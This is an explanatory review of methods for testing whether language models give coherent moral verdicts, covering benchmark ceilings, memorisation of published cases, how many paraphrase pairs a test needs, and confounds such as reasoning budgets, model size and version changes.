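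Near-perfect scores on ETHICS are also hard to interpret. The benchmark is meant to cover theories such as utilitarianism and deontology, but online workers wrote the examples for those theories, and Clausen and colleagues argue that some of these examples concern etiquette or personal preference. If 5% of a test's labels are doubtful, a model that scores 99% may have learned the labellers' habits rather than better moral judgment.

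MMLU includes a subject called Moral Scenarios, in which each question describes two short situations and asks which of them involve clear wrongdoing by ordinary American standards. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, on about 17 of these questions. The average score was 61.5%, well below the ceiling. A model must judge both situations correctly to score, so this would correspond to about 78% accuracy on single judgments if errors were independent. The average includes DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 29% across all the subjects tested, close to guessing. This may be due to a problem with reading its answers.

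When GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe key things indirectly instead of naming them, the average fell to 41.6%, a drop of about 20 answers out of 100. Reddy and Karmakar see this as a sign of memorisation, citing a web search that found six of nine sampled philosophy questions and two of nine from Moral Disputes. But neither subject is Moral Scenarios, which was not among the 15 subjects with the most matches. The rewritten questions may simply be harder, since an indirect description can hide what made an act wrong.

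High accuracy on an easy test limits how incoherent a model can appear. Suppose a model must answer "wrong" or "not wrong" to two wordings of each case, and it matches the label on a share *a* of the cases in each wording. It contradicts itself only where it matches the label in one wording and misses it in the other, so

contradictions ≤ 2(1 − *a*).

A model with 95% accuracy can contradict itself on at most 10% of cases. At 70% accuracy, it could do so on anywhere from 0% to 60%. Accuracy is therefore little guide to coherence until scores are close to the maximum, and then most models look coherent. Clausen and colleagues cite a study of paraphrased moral questions, which also found accuracy to be a poor substitute for consistency.

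### How many pairs a test needs

Madur's ten paraphrase pairs show how a ceiling hides differences between models. Every model matched on nine or ten pairs in both modes. The exact 95% confidence interval for true consistency is 56% to 99.7% for a model that matches on nine pairs and 69% to 100% for one that matches on all ten. These intervals largely overlap, so the test can't distinguish a model that scores nine from one that scores ten.

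The number of pairs needed to separate two models depends on their true rates of consistency, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With rates of 95% and 98%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009, or about 585 pairs. Giving both models the same pairs can reduce this number. If the more consistent model contradicted itself only on pairs where the other also did, about 260 would be enough.

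A three-point gap is easier to detect near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale, where separating 50% from 53% would take more than 4,000 pairs. But models near the ceiling have little room left to improve, and going from 95% to 98% already removes three fifths of a model's contradictions. As contradictions become rarer, it takes more pairs to detect a similar proportional improvement.

| Contradictions fall from | To | Pairs needed for each model |
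|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 5% | 2% | 585 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

Testing models on a small number of hard dilemmas takes less work than testing them on thousands of easy ones. If models contradict themselves on 40% of the hard dilemmas, a researcher could detect a halving of that rate with 80 pairs. The result would apply only to dilemmas of that kind, but those are where a model's advice is least predictable.

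### Fresh, private and rewritten tests

One remedy is to use material newer than the training data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected their dilemmas from Reddit posts written between January and March 2025 to reduce overlap with the training data of the models they tested. Models released in 2026 may well have trained on the same posts, so anyone who repeats the experiment with current models would need newer posts. A change in the flip rate could then come from the new dilemmas rather than the models. Al-Lawati and colleagues make the same objection to tests that developers keep updating.

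Private tests avoid most leakage, but outsiders can't check the cases. This is a particular problem for tests of coherence, because a reader needs to see both versions of a case to judge whether they differ in a morally relevant way. Running a private test on a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that trains it.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests as a model's stored internal calculations instead of readable text. A model could continue from them to produce an answer but could not easily learn from them. Readers would see only a sample of the cases in plain language, so the proposal shares the main weakness of private tests.

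Rewriting old questions takes less work, and Sun, Wang and colleagues tested how well it works in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025). They took ten models with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters, checked that none had been trained on any of five benchmarks, and then deliberately trained each model on the test questions. They compared 20 ways of updating a benchmark. Some kept the meaning of the questions, for example by swapping in synonyms, translating the text or reordering the options, while others created new questions from the old ones.

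They scored each method on two properties. Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals. Suppose a model gets questions 1, 2 and 5 right on a five-question test. On the rewritten test it gets 1, 2, 4 and 5 right, so fidelity is 80%. After training on the original questions, it gets all five rewritten ones right, so resistance is also 80%.

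No method had significantly higher resistance across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both resistance and testing the same ability as the original questions. Replacing a question with an unrelated one, for example, would give high resistance but would no longer test the same ability.

This matters because coherence tests rely on many of the same rewordings. If training on one wording helps a model with another, agreement between paraphrases does not rule out memorisation. The size of the effect on moral verdicts is unknown, because the benchmarks covered general knowledge, science, arithmetic and reading, with only some moral questions in MMLU, and the training was more direct than most models' accidental exposure.

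### Generated cases and famous ones

Generated cases are better for testing coherence than accuracy, because a coherence test needs only two versions of a case that deserve the same verdict, not a correct answer for every new case. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) is an early example of building dilemmas by a fixed procedure. Galatolo and colleagues cite a test that generates its prompts as it runs, on which models did much worse than expected from their results on fixed tests.

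Clausen and colleagues warn that generated cases can have an artificial style, and that using one model's output to test another is partly circular. The logic program used in *Consistency Is Not Validity* removed 29 of 185 candidate dilemmas because one of the duties was impossible or both could be fulfilled. But this check depends on a model translating each story accurately into logical statements. Models have also probably read the books.

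Haas and colleagues call for adversarial cases that models have not seen. Their example, as UAB Reporter describes it, involves artificial insemination and "a father becoming his own half-brother". A model that judged cases by their resemblance to familiar ones might condemn this one because it reads like a discussion of incest.

The most direct test of memory would compare famous cases with new ones of the same structure. Researchers have done this for arithmetic by replacing a popular set of school problems with an unpublished set made to mirror it. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 13% in some model families. The nearest moral equivalent is an experiment in *R.U.Psycho?* by Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), which pairs a trolley choice with a matching one about a crashing aeroplane. They included it to demonstrate software for running psychological tests on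 models, and a single pair of cases could not measure how much of a model's coherence comes from memory.

Even a good set of matched cases would not settle whether a model has learned a principle or a stock answer. A student who learns about the trolley problem in a seminar and later applies the lesson to a case about a dam has learned a principle, and a model that recognises the same structure in any setting may have done much the same. To test this, researchers could reverse the numbers of lives at stake in both the famous and the new cases. A model with a principle would change its verdict in both, while one with a stock answer would tend to keep its verdict in the famous case.

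### Reasoning, or some other difference

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the trolley and footbridge cases to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a reasoning-trained model, 1,000 times each. The answers from o1-mini were more utilitarian, and the researchers raised the possibility that smarter models are more utilitarian in general. But o1-mini differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training, so something else could have caused the difference.

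Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four models, including GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training. With the original prompt, GPT-4o mini chose to pull the lever 99% of the time, so that answer evidently doesn't require reasoning. Himmelreich then used four versions of each question: the original, one with "No" before "Yes", one with a description of the case, and one about whether the act was "morally permissible".

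| Model | Reasoning-trained | Trolley, lowest to highest share of "Yes" (%) | Footbridge, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 14–100 | 0–0 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 88–100 | 0–92 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 100–100 | 2–71 |
| o3 | Yes | 86–97 | 5–43 |

On the trolley dilemma, the reasoning models were much steadier than GPT-4o but not clearly steadier than GPT-4o mini. On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o was the steadiest of all. A researcher who tested only one could have concluded that reasoning improves coherence or that it harms it, depending on the dilemma. Refusals account for much of the variation in the reasoning models' responses. GPT-4o mini's jump to 92% on the question about permissibility is not necessarily a contradiction, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

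A model's answers can change between two days of testing. GPT-4o answered "Yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, with the same version number, settings and prompt. Himmelreich suggests OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model. Anyone who tests thinking mode one week and ordinary mode the next could mistake such a change for an effect of thinking. Alternating the two modes within one session would avoid this.

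### Size, distillation, versions and budgets

Developers often keep model sizes secret, so comparisons by size may rely on estimates. Errors in these estimates matter less when the models span a wide range of sizes. Takemoto's study of the Moral Machine covers such a wide range that an estimate wrong by a factor of two moves a model by only 8% of the range on a logarithmic scale. For the three GPT-5.4 tiers, outsiders can assume only the order of sizes, so they cannot calculate how much improvement a given increase in size brings.

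A model's published parameter count can also be misleading. Qwen3.5 397B uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It has more than five times as many parameters as an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model but uses only about a quarter as many per token. A study that ranks models by one of these measures could find a trend that disappears under the other.

Distillation may make a small model as coherent as the larger one used to train it, but it can also pass on contamination. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that a model may absorb test material this way even if its developer kept the test itself out of the training data.

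A newer version of a model differs from an older one in several ways, and published tests have had more time to enter its training data. If it gives steadier answers to an old test such as MoralChoice, the cause could be better judgment, different fine-tuning or familiarity with the cases. Comparing several sizes from one release removes most of these differences. Researchers can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by comparing a base model with versions tuned from it, as Cheung and colleagues did with Llama 3.1.

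Differences in reasoning budget are the main problem when comparing models in thinking mode. Madur aimed to use each developer's lightest setting, but these settings are not equivalent. Anthropic's was a cap of 1,024 tokens, Google's was "low", OpenAI's was "medium", and DeepSeek and Qwen had only an on–off switch. Madur also ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at zero temperature and the Anthropic and OpenAI models at their default settings, which affects how often each model contradicts itself by chance. Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro was excluded because its reasoning cannot be set below "low". Testing one model at several budgets would show whether coherence rises steadily with the amount of reasoning, without the need to compare developers.

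None of the coherence studies discussed here covers a model released since September 2026. Madur's five models were released by April 2026, and *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published in October 2026, trained a Gemma 4 model. Trends among earlier models may not continue in newer ones, particularly where developers have changed how they train models to reason.

### Which trends are most exposed

The table ranks the main reported trends from least to most exposed to these problems. A trend can be exposed and still be real.

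| Reported trend | Memorised cases | Ceiling | Differences other than the one studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models more often favour the same outcome when "no" changes its effect (Lee and colleagues) | Low | Low | Moderate: possible distillation |
| A larger Llama model changes fewer answers when labels and layout change (Oh and Demberg) | Moderate | Low | Moderate: slightly different versions |
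| Reasoning raises GPT-5.4's scores on the value ladders (Ajayi and colleagues) | Low | Low | High: different prompts and a tight output limit |
| More capable models follow their stated values more closely (*Mind the Gap*) | Low | Low | High: many developers, and a result that depends on the method |
| Preference cycles become rarer with capability (Mazeika and colleagues) | Moderate | High | High: many developers |
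| Paraphrase consistency stays high with thinking on (Madur) | High | High | Moderate: same weights, unequal budgets |

Lee and colleagues' result comes first here because a model that gives a stock reply to both versions of a dilemma scores lower. They also chose dilemmas on which moral theories conflict, which makes a single memorised verdict less likely. The highest score was 84%, which left room for differences between models to appear. If developers distilled the smaller models from larger ones, the true effect of size may be larger than the measured effect.

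Models are unlikely to have memorised the choices used to test for preference cycles, such as one between a kayak and a carbon tax. However, the measure of capability is an exam whose questions are widely available online, and a model trained on them would appear more capable than it is. This would probably obscure the trend more than create it. The ceiling matters more, because once cycles fall below 1%, the test can hardly distinguish the most capable models from each other.

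Memorisation could also easily explain Takemoto's trend towards average human choices, because the Moral Machine's results have been public since 2018, but the trend measures agreement with people rather than coherence. Madur's paraphrase result ranks last because many of the study's scenarios are well known and its ten pairs leave no room to detect an improvement. The study's main strength is that it keeps the weights fixed, but this solves neither problem.
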